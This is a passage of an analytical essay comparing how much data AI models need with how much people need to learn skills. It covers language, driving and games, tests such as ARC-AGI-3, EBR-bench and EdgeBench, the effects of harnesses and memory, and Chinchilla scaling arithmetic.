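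Human skill in these jobs therefore seems to come mostly from general knowledge, advisers and recognising bad situations early. Companies and armies also improve without anyone learning much, because badly run firms close and losing generals get replaced. A company could do something similar with AI by starting many small firms and keeping the ones that work, as long as the public tolerated the number of failures.

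In business, an AI that manages a firm only as well as an average executive would be valuable if it cost much less or could run ten thousand firms at once. It would still have to remember its own policies and keep enough cash on hand. In war, how good an AI commander needs to be depends on the enemy. It might easily be better than the average general of the past two centuries and still lose to a human staff that uses AI for tasks with plenty of data but makes the decisions itself.

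## How much more data machines need than people

The tests of AI shopkeepers, executives and commanders mostly measured how well a trained model performs, and hardly measured how much experience it would need to improve. People who say that AI learns slowly are usually comparing all the data that went into a machine with everything a person needed to learn the same skill. By that comparison, machines use thousands to millions of times as much data as people, but the ratio depends heavily on what one counts.

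### Words, miles and games

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. A child is awake for roughly 100,000 hours before adulthood, which makes about 200 million words. Developers train the leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as much language as the person, and one trained on 100 trillion gets 500,000 times as much. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which would require 200 trillion tokens. Tokens are shorter than words on average, so a careful count would lower these ratios by about a quarter, but this correction is small because the amount of training data is itself uncertain by a factor of ten.

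The same comparison can be made for driving. A teenager needs about 20 to 30 hours of practice to learn to drive, or 600 to 900 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles by October 2026, according to its parent company's chief executive, cited in 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla's customers had driven 14 billion miles by late August using Full Self-Driving, which requires human supervision, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*.

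A common example from games is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of human players in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It began by imitating 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play if each lasted ten minutes. Twelve versions then trained for 44 days by playing thousands of games at once. At the speeds DeepMind published, that comes to roughly 13,300 years of play across the twelve. A gifted person can reach the same league with less than a year of play, counting only time spent playing.

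| Skill | Person | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 200 million words | 10 to 100 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Driving (Waymo) | 600 to 900 miles | 300 million miles | 330,000 to 500,000 |
| Driving (Tesla) | 600 to 900 miles | 14 billion miles | 16 million to 23 million |
| StarCraft II | Up to 1 year of play | 13,300 years of play | At least 13,300 |

A ratio like this doesn't measure data efficiency, because the two learners don't end up equally skilled. A model that has read 100 trillion tokens can discuss tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no adult can do after 200 million words. Newly licensed teenagers are among the worst drivers, while Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had. Nobody knows how much data either machine would have needed just to match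 the person.

Researchers can also train a language model on no more text than a child gets. The BabyLM contest limits training text to 100 million words. Some winning models score very well on grammar tests, but they contain little knowledge of the world and couldn't do an office job.

Fleet mileage is an especially poor measure of how much data a machine needs, because the count keeps rising after the machine has learned to drive. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020, and it opened a driverless service to the public that October. Using 20 million miles would cut the ratio in the table to between 22,000 and 33,000. But road mileage leaves out simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an automated critic that reviews millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones.

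Tesla's record is another reason not to rely on mileage. Its customers had driven more than forty times as far as Waymo's cars, yet its driverless taxi business is much smaller. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's robotaxis had covered 10 million miles by December 2026. The company didn't make clear whether some of those miles were driven with a supervisor on board. Through February, its fleet in Austin had about four times as many crashes per mile as human drivers in similar conditions, according to Electrek. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, once indicated that 6 billion miles of data would be enough and later raised the figure to 10 billion.

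Tesla's cars have driven many more miles than Waymo's, but Tesla is not far ahead in skill. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Miles also differ in how useful they are for training, and a network probably learns less from a thousand miles of empty highway than from one awkward junction.

### What a person brings to the task

Samuel Knoche argues in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) that most of the data gap between machines and people comes from unfair comparisons. Knoche likens a teenager's driving lessons to fine-tuning after about two decades of pretraining. Before the first lesson, the teenager can already judge distances, recognise a cyclist and guess that a child may be running after a ball.

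Counting those earlier years makes the gap much smaller. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 300 million miles took 10 million hours, or about 110 times as long. Tesla's 14 billion miles took 470 million hours, about 5,000 times as long. Patel makes the same adjustment and says the gap is still at least three or four orders of magnitude for both companies. That is right for Tesla, but it is right for Waymo only if simulated driving counts.

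In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much this earlier knowledge matters. They built a simple game where the player must take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. Players got no instructions, and no reward until they reached the door with the key. The researchers then changed how things looked but kept the layout and solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

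| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects look misleading (spikes appear as ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background textures hide platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Background textures, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
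| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all the cues hidden, people moved around almost at random, and some said they could finish only by memorising the route. The researchers more than doubled the pay because so many people gave up, which suggests this version was harder than the 20-minute figure indicates.

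Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning program with no prior knowledge on a smaller game of the same kind. Most of the changes didn't affect it, but it slowed down when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The program needed about 4 million actions to finish the smaller game, while people needed about 3,000 with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. It therefore needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did with the normal pictures, and about 600 times as many with the unfamiliar ones.

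If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold on the smaller game too, a gap of more than a hundred times would remain. Earlier knowledge would still explain part of that gap, because the players knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. The experiment shows that earlier knowledge explains a large part of people's speed, but it can't show whether a better way of learning explains the rest.

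Earlier knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people assumed a princess was the goal, walked straight to her and missed the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues did roughly the reverse of Dubey's experiment. They wrote ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program by hand, and it learned simple video games about as quickly as people do. The result makes it more plausible that the right starting knowledge is enough for learning at human speed. But the program wasn't a neural network, and the experiment doesn't show how a network would acquire that knowledge.

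The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, on Gwern.net, lists several comparisons in which neither side has a large head start, and says networks do about as well as people or animals in them. In one, researchers raised newborn chicks in chambers where a screen showed them a single object. They then trained a network on a simulated chick's view of the same chambers. Both the chicks and the network learned to recognise the object from new angles. The essay treats such results as a puzzle because networks that learn quickly in narrow tests still need trillions of tokens to become generally useful.

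### Evolution and the senses

If childhood counts as training data, hundreds of millions of years of evolution might count too. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store that much learning. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and only 1 or 2% of it codes for proteins. Each letter carries two bits, so the whole genome would fit into about 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a full byte per letter.) The parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. A brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so the genome has only one bit for every 16,000 or more synapses and can't contain anything like a trained network.

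The genome can contain some skills, since a foal can stand within an hour or two of birth. A short program can also learn very well. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good goals to guide it, while the learning itself happens during each lifetime. If so, evolution does explain why people need so little data, but AI developers would still have to discover those settings and goals. This supports the difficulty premise more than it weakens it, though a description short enough to fit in the genome may also be short enough for researchers to find.

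A count of words also leaves out what people see, hear and touch. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. In 100,000 waking hours, that comes to 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. A hundred trillion tokens, stored at 16 bits each, come to 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. By this measure, a young adult has received more than twice as much data as the model.

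But most of those bits are repetition. Someone who stares at a wall for a minute receives 600 million bits and learns almost nothing. For this reason, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* dismisses raw sensory totals as meaningless, and adds that fairly small models can learn to handle images and sound. Patel puts the sensory experience of a whole childhood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 10 to 100 billion tokens, the gap between machines and people would be a factor of 100 to 10,000.

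Patel also points out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This is good evidence that sight doesn't supply the missing data, even though it accounts for most of the bits the senses take in. The evidence is weaker for the senses as a whole, because a blind child still has hearing, touch and a body to explore with, and one sense may substitute for another.

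He also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, and that this is still enough. The low word count seems doubtful for a child whose family signs fluently all day. Deaf children who get little language of any kind in their early years often have lasting difficulties with it, so the amount seems to matter, at least at the low end.

People may also get more from their data because they choose it. A child can ask about what puzzles them, whereas a model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next. In theory, choosing well could enormously reduce the number of examples needed. However, the Gwern.net essay observes that children will watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random, which is not how an ideal experimenter would behave.

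### The cost of one more skill

The arguments about evolution, childhood and the senses concern the *total* data behind a learner. The *marginal* amount, which is what it takes to teach the finished learner one more skill, can be completely different. If preparing a learner takes *B* examples and each further skill takes *m*, then learning *k* skills takes

*B* + *k* × *m*

Suppose a machine needs a million times as much preparation as a person (*B*) but no more examples for each new skill (*m*). An employer who gave it an unfamiliar task would notice no difference between it and a person. A machine that needed only as much preparation as a person, but a thousand times as many examples for each new skill, would be useless in a job that offers twenty examples, even though its preparation was efficient.

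Patel thinks that current models do badly on both counts. Someone with an ordinary education doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies hire experts in such numbers to teach skills to models that have already finished pretraining. He also says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI systems have had millions of hours of demonstrations and still can't do complex, open-ended jobs with one. The person has had years of practice with human arms, but a robotics company can't wait years for its machine to get similar practice.

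A defender of current models could reply that a model can often use a new programming language after reading the manual in its input. Each new skill therefore takes a lot of data if training must put it into the model's parameters, but much less if the model can pick it up in context. Experiments are needed to determine how far learning in context extends to truly unfamiliar work.

Waymo's expansion gives a rough idea of how much more data a new city requires. The company certainly didn't need another 300 million miles for each one. It opened its service in both Dallas and Houston in February 2026, and by July it was operating in more than ten cities and was about to start driving without a specialist at the wheel in four others. But Waymo still maps each new city in detail and tests its cars there before the public can ride in them, whereas a teenager who has learned to drive in Dallas can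 drive in Denver right away.

### Could a machine learn to drive as a teenager does?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with all of Waymo's training data. In a reply to Knoche, he proposed a fairer test, in which any known general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then get 30 hours in a real car with very little instruction. Byrnes thinks no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, somebody would have used it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

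Knoche disagreed that it would be so much easier, because the resulting network might be too big for a car's computer and this kind of learning would probably need more computing power in other ways too. Knoche gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, a system that learns games partly by simulating them, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current in-car hardware. Knoche conceded that researchers are still missing a few ideas, especially about how a machine can apply what it learns in one setting to another.

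Two years of nonstop driving is about 17,500 hours. That is a fifth of the teenager's 90,000 waking hours, so Knoche's imagined machine would need less total experience than the person. But it would need 600 to 900 times as much driving practice as the teenager gets. Knoche could therefore win the bet without meeting Byrnes's challenge, which concerns the last 30 hours.

The size of the computer is a better explanation for why no company sells such a car than for why no laboratory has built one, because a research vehicle could carry far more hardware and a laboratory could run the whole test in a simulator. Knoche offered no example of an algorithm that had passed the test, so Byrnes seems to be right about current algorithms.

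A better algorithm isn't necessarily decades away, and Byrnes doesn't think it is. He takes the brain as evidence that a much better one exists, and guesses that once someone finds it, a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a human-level AI. Knoche expects most improvements in data efficiency to require more computing power.

### The gap that the necessity premise needs

Defenders of the necessity premise have to show that a trained model starting certain jobs, such as chief executive, needs far more real experience of the job than a well-prepared person does. In the earlier illustration, a machine that needed five times as many outcomes as a person would never become competent. A fivefold gap there would support the premise more than a 500,000-fold gap in pretraining, because AI companies can get the text for pretraining and need to pretrain each model only once.

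The total amount of data can still matter when the data needed for preparation is scarce. A new chief executive, for example, draws on decades in other jobs, and Reed's argument implies that hardly anybody has recorded such experience in a usable form. If a model needs a hundred times as much comparable experience as a person does before it can learn from a handful of decisions, it may never get enough. Counting words and miles can't settle whether that is so, because text is plentiful and cars can always drive more miles.

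## Whether current models learn a new task from experience

In the earlier formula, *m* is the number of examples a trained learner needs to learn one more skill. Three tests from 2026 come close to measuring *m* for AI models, and their results seem at first to conflict. On 1 July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that leading models played no better after thirty playthroughs than at the start. On 7 July, *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, reported that AI agents' learning speed was doubling about every three months. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved unfamiliar computer games in fewer moves than people typically need.

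The models' parameters stay fixed in all three tests, so the tests measure in-context learning, helped by any notes the model can write and reread.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games from ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win, using only very basic knowledge of things like objects and space.

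ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't choose for their skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. The test checks whether a model finishes and compares its number of actions with this baseline. This makes it unusually relevant to the necessity premise, because a model gains experience with the game only by acting, not by thinking between actions.

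ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still use fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games. It now finds that leading models are generally about as efficient as people once they understand how a game works.

The comparison probably favors Astra slightly. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and they tried about nine games per session. They had a reason to finish quickly but no reason to limit their actions, so many of them may have pressed buttons to see what happened. Astra could think at length before each move. On the other hand, the human baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level.

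Developers can also train a model on similar games, and ARC Prize has put some of its own online. Such training would make Astra's result weaker evidence of general intelligence, but it matters less to the argument about data. If practice on plentiful games lets a model learn a new one in a few dozen moves, the model still needs little of the scarce data, which is experience with the new game.

### How a harness handles memory

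Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to its task. After each action, it assembles the model's next input, which is the model's only source of information about the game so far.

ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. If a model works out on its twelfth move that a door opens only when two blocks match, but writes down only the door's position, it may have to work out the rule again by its thirtieth move. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it replaces older material with something shorter when the conversation gets too long (compaction).

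ARC Prize ran both versions at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra did almost equally well however little it thought before each move. When it wasn't, Astra missed more than a third of the score even at maximum effort. The model is the same in both columns, so most of its losses under the standard harness probably came from forgetting rather than from failing to work out the rules. With that harness, the low-effort run also cost more than the maximum-effort run, about $38,000 compared with $26,000, presumably because a model that hasn't understood a game keeps making moves.

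OpenAI advertised the higher figure. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) points out that each score the company published was the highest from any effort setting. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that companies can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly, which helps their marketing. The effort setting makes little difference here, since the lowest score with the Provider Adapter was 96.7%, but the choice of harness changes the score by 37 points.

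OpenAI says in a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra* that its harness changes two settings to match real use more closely and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. This defence is fair because customers can use the same features. But the footnote mentions only Astra, so Astra's 99.9% may not be comparable with the 7.8% OpenAI lists for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra is far ahead of both even at 62.7%.

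Some of what Astra learned is visible in its notes. It invented a shorthand for each game's rules and for plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a third harness that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. This resembles Patel's idea of a model that practises in a simulation built from its own experience. The approach works well in ARC-AGI-3 because the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a correct simulator stays correct.

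### Thirty playthroughs of a board game

People in ARC Prize's sessions spent about ten minutes on each game. Epoch AI wanted a game that takes much longer to learn, and chose *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness. The test uses the opening segment, which takes an experienced person two to four hours to play, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so models' weak vision is not much of a handicap.

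In the July version of the test, EBR-bench, each model got the rulebook, a card database and a map. Each model played the segment ten or thirty times, was told that only the last fifth of its playthroughs would count, and could take notes throughout. An experienced human player had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored far below that, and their scores were about as low at the end of thirty playthroughs as at the beginning.

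The models' main weakness was managing fatigue. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 points a round and gets about 15 rounds a day. A player who moves at random takes 3.5 points a round and gets only about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got fewer than eight. The models also experimented very little. The best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, yet every model spent at least half of its practice games on a single type of deck, and some never tried another.

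Epoch AI then gave the models a guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of, but they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Failing to draw lessons from practice can't have been the whole problem, because the models still played poorly when given the lessons. Patel's saxophone comparison, in which no set of notes can replace practice, looks about half right here, since general advice was not enough but a later guide with step-by-step instructions made up for more of the missing skill.

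### One card, and then real improvement

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes how the test changed after July. The most useful change was a direct measure of learning:

learning score = result after eight practice games − result with no practice

Each result is the better of two scored games. The learning score is the number of additional objectives a model achieves with practice, so a model that achieves 9 without practice and 12 with it scores 3, and a model that achieves 15 either way scores 0.

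In July, models' learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. Practice can make a model worse if it writes bad notes. Generality Labs, which audited the test for Epoch AI, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes, but Epoch AI refused because keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure.

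OpenAI's later model, Astra, got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, which lists the work of one of the test's designers. The card lets a player avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used it without discovering how strong it was, but the best of Epoch AI's human recruits had also exploited it.

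Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure more than whether a model can find "one weird trick". The ban makes sense for the test, but finding tricks like this is a large part of what people learn when they get good at a game. It is less clear that Astra learned the trick by playing. It might have worked out how powerful the card is from its text, and a perfect final score doesn't show which happened.

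Models have kept improving without the card. Since Astra's release, Epoch AI has seen leading models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a learning score of 5 objectives in one experimental setting, while other leading models scored 2 to 3. Most recently, Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, and that they improve almost as much as people do. The title of the July report was out of date within about half a year.

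For the human side of that comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people at $30 an hour, two of whom dropped out. They played through a text interface very like the models' and could spend up to 60 hours. Nobody can make a person play once with practice and once without, so Epoch AI subtracts each person's result in the first two games from their result in the last two. The players knew that the early games wouldn't count, which may have lowered those scores and exaggerated how much people learned. If so, the gap between the models' learning and people's is even smaller than the title suggests. Each model's figure comes from only about five runs, so small differences between models mean little.

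Memory handling also affected scores in this test. In August, Epoch AI compared runs that compacted the input at 250,000 tokens with runs that compacted it only when the model's full window was nearly used up. With the smaller limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Using the better limit for each model raised its score by about as much as the first strategy guide did.

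### Twelve hours on one job

*EdgeBench* is closer to paid work. Its 134 tasks include software engineering, data analysis from working scientists, legal and financial documents, machine-checked proofs and a few games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task, and an agent gets at least 12. The agent can test its work locally at any time, and it can also submit the work to a separate judge, which runs hidden checks and returns a score or comments.

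In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, 27 of which improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The agent ended a long stretch of failed attempts by concentrating on its figures for the speed and separation of the colliding objects, after the judge's comments showed that these were the weakest part.

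Single tasks progress in jumps like these, but the average over all 134 follows a smooth curve:

*S*(*t*) = *A* / (1 + (*t*₀ / *t*)^*β*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the best score after *t* hours, *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches, *t*₀ is the time it takes to reach half of that ceiling, and *β* sets how sharply the score rises around that point. The curve fits all five models in the main study very closely. *EdgeBench* suggests that it has this shape because each solved part of a task makes related parts easier. Progress is then slow at first, when little is solved, and again near the end, when little remains. The close fit is only weak evidence for this exact formula, since other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, and a best score can never fall, which makes any average look smoother.

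Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the five, averaged 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. A curve with a ceiling of about 54, a halfway time of about 50 minutes and a *β* of about 1.06 closely reproduces its published scores. That curve flattens so much that another twelve hours of work would add only about 1.5 points.

### Does "learning speed" measure learning?

To compare generations of models, ByteDance's researchers picked 18 tasks on which all the models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points. They defined learning speed as the average gain in score over the next two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A trend line through the top two models at each date gives a doubling time of about three months. Learning speed measured this way can't keep doubling for long,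 because scores stop at 100.

Starting from similar scores removes only some of the effect of prior skill. Two programmers may both fail on the first try because they misread the required file format. If one has twenty years of experience, that person will improve more in the next two hours without necessarily learning more. Choosing tasks with similar first attempts may even make this problem worse, because a newer model's greater knowledge can then show up only in the later gains. A model that works faster will also appear to learn faster, since progress is measured by hours instead of attempts. However, the researchers have evidence that more frequent submissions aren't the main cause, because later models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements.

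A separate experiment tested whether experience helps. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 worked either for 12 hours continuously or in six fresh two-hour attempts, with only the best attempt counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1. *EdgeBench* takes the difference as proof that agents learn from experience and don't just get lucky with repeated tries.

Luck can't explain that difference, but it could come from the files the continuous agent kept rather than from learning. An agent that has written half of a large program after two hours can write the other half in the next two, even if it has learned nothing, while the restarted agent has to begin again with an empty folder. A cleaner experiment would delete the program and keep the agent's notes, or give the agent a second task of the same kind.

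### Why the tests disagree

The tests in the two July studies measure different things. Both studies tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why one found steady gains and the other found none.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | EBR-bench | *EdgeBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 10 minutes a game for a person | 2 to 4 hours a playthrough for a person, usually ten playthroughs | At least 12 hours a task for an agent |
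| Feedback | The game changes after each action | The game changes each turn, but the player must discover the objectives | Local tests, and a judge's response to each submission |
| Familiarity | New games with no instructions | An obscure game with a rulebook | Mostly familiar kinds of work |
| What carries over | Rules learned on earlier moves and levels | Lessons only, since each game starts afresh | Lessons and all the unfinished work |

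*Earthborne Rangers* is the purest test of whether a model learns lasting lessons, because every playthrough starts from the same point. A model gains nothing from the last game unless it worked out why things went wrong and wrote that down in a form it could use. By contrast, an agent working on a single *EdgeBench* task can improve by fixing the latest problem identified in the judge's feedback. In July, models could use feedback this way but couldn't yet do much to carry lessons from one playthrough to the next.

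Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain why models fail. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test on *Slay the Spire*, a nearly decade-old card-based video game, and its 2026 sequel. Models know a lot about the original and less about the sequel. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but top human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel, so Astra was no further behind them in the newer game. Its score in the original can't have come only from what people had written about that game.

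By late 2026, the best models could learn some unfamiliar games from about as little experience as people need, so it is no longer true that machines always need thousands of times more examples for each new skill. But a player sees the result of a game within hours and can start again after losing, which an executive or a general cannot do.

### From a week of practice to a year on the job

Within one long task, a model can already use in-context learning to notice a pattern, write it down and act on it later, as an employee does over a first year. With continual learning, it would have to do the same across hundreds of tasks, and it would often have to choose which details to keep months before anyone knew which mattered.

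The amount of material is itself a problem. At Patel's estimate of 2,000 words an hour, someone who works full time for six months hears and reads about 2 million words, or roughly 2.7 million tokens. That is nearly three times the million-token window that Opus 4.8 had in *EdgeBench*, and the estimate leaves out everything on the person's screen. EBR-bench limits models to 250,000 tokens, so they have to compact their input several times during a single playthrough, which a person finishes in an afternoon. A larger window helps on some work. *EdgeBench* found that on 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one, although it could save notes and files in both cases.

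OpenAI has tried another approach in Codex, its coding agent. Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows, so it may be able to recover an old test result it never wrote down. This could prevent some of the failures of AI-run businesses, such as the San Francisco shopkeeper that forgot its own attendance policy, but only if something prompts the model to search.

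Keeping the record is also easier than continuing to improve. Epoch AI ran EBR-bench with eighteen playthroughs as well as ten, but dropped the longer version in September because the extra games made little difference. Ten playthroughs take a person 20 to 40 hours, or about a working week, and most people keep improving at a new job for much longer than that. The newest models might benefit from the extra games, since they are the first to gain much from ten.

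Changing the parameters could in principle turn such lessons into lasting skill. But Cursor's model learns from 400 million requests a day, and a firm whose employees sent an AI system 10,000 requests a day would need about 110 years to produce that many.

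## Whether scale or better methods can close the gap

A firm that can't wait 110 years needs a training method that gets more out of each example. In 2021, Kokotajlo expected AI to take decades to match human data efficiency (the difficulty premise), partly because a rough trend suggested that even much larger networks would fall short. A year later, DeepMind researchers published a formula that quantifies that trend.

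### How much data a larger model saves

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a scaling law to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the group built:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. *A* and *B* set the scale of those two terms, while *α* and *β* set how fast they shrink. In the original fit *α* is 0.34 and *β* is 0.28, so ten times as much text removes a little under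 half of the third term.

Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. If a developer has divided it in the best way, making the model 1% larger and using 1% less text leaves the loss unchanged. The extra parameters lower the second term by *α*%, and the missing text raises the third by *β*%, so

*α* × *A*/*N*^*α* = *β* × *B*/*D*^*β*

The second term is therefore *β*/*α* times the third. Now let *N* grow without limit, so that the second term disappears. The developer can remove text until the third term is as large as the two were together, which is 1 + *β*/*α* times its old size. That cuts the amount of text by a factor of

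(1 + *β*/*α*)^(1/*β*)

With the original exponents, this is about 8.5. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the original fit was inaccurate. Their corrected exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, give about 7.

| Size of the model, compared with the best use of compute | Data saving, original fit | Data saving, corrected fit | Training compute (original fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times | 2.7 times |
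| 20 times | 4.5 times | 4.1 times | 4.4 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times | 17 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times | 6.3 times | 140 times |
| Infinite | 8.5 times | 7.1 times | No limit |

Patel rounds the limit to ten. He thinks people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models, so he concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

His calculation assumes a model that makes the best use of its training compute, but the leading models don't. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers overtrain them by up to a hundredfold, because a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run than a large one. Suppose such a model has a tenth of the ideal number of parameters and ten times the ideal amount of text, for the same compute. Its second term is then about 3.4 times its third, and the same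 derivation gives a data saving of around 200 times. Much of that saving would only undo the developers' choice to train smaller models on more text to save money. Still, size could explain more than a factor of ten of the gap.

The largest models in the original fit had about 16 billion parameters, so every figure for enormous models is an extrapolation.

### Is the brain just a very large network?

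A human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses. Patel guesses that a frontier model has 5 trillion parameters, so if each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times larger. Knoche gets a ratio of about 15 from the rumoured size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

Knoche thinks this explains part of people's data efficiency. An animal can't live ten times as long to collect more experience, but evolution could give it more synapses, though it would then need more food. The result was a huge network that learns from very little data, which would be a very inefficient use of a fixed computing budget. Cars can collect more data, but their networks have to fit in the onboard computer. Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most. With *N* fixed, the loss can never fall below *E* + *A*/*N*^*α*, so beyond some point extra miles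 hardly help.

According to the table, however, making a model 20 times larger reduces the data it needs by only a factor of four or five. Counting each synapse as a thousand parameters would change little, because even infinite size would reduce the data needed only by a limited amount. Size could explain why humans learn from so little data only if the formula did not hold for networks far too large for their data.

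*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that training very large networks differently could close the gap with human data efficiency. Normal training may lead a network to a solution that relies on memorising, while a vastly oversized network, trained in very large steps on a small and varied dataset, might jump to one that generalises. The network would perform badly until near the end of training, so a developer watching the loss might give up too soon. The essay presents this as speculation and suggests testing it on models with several trillion parameters.

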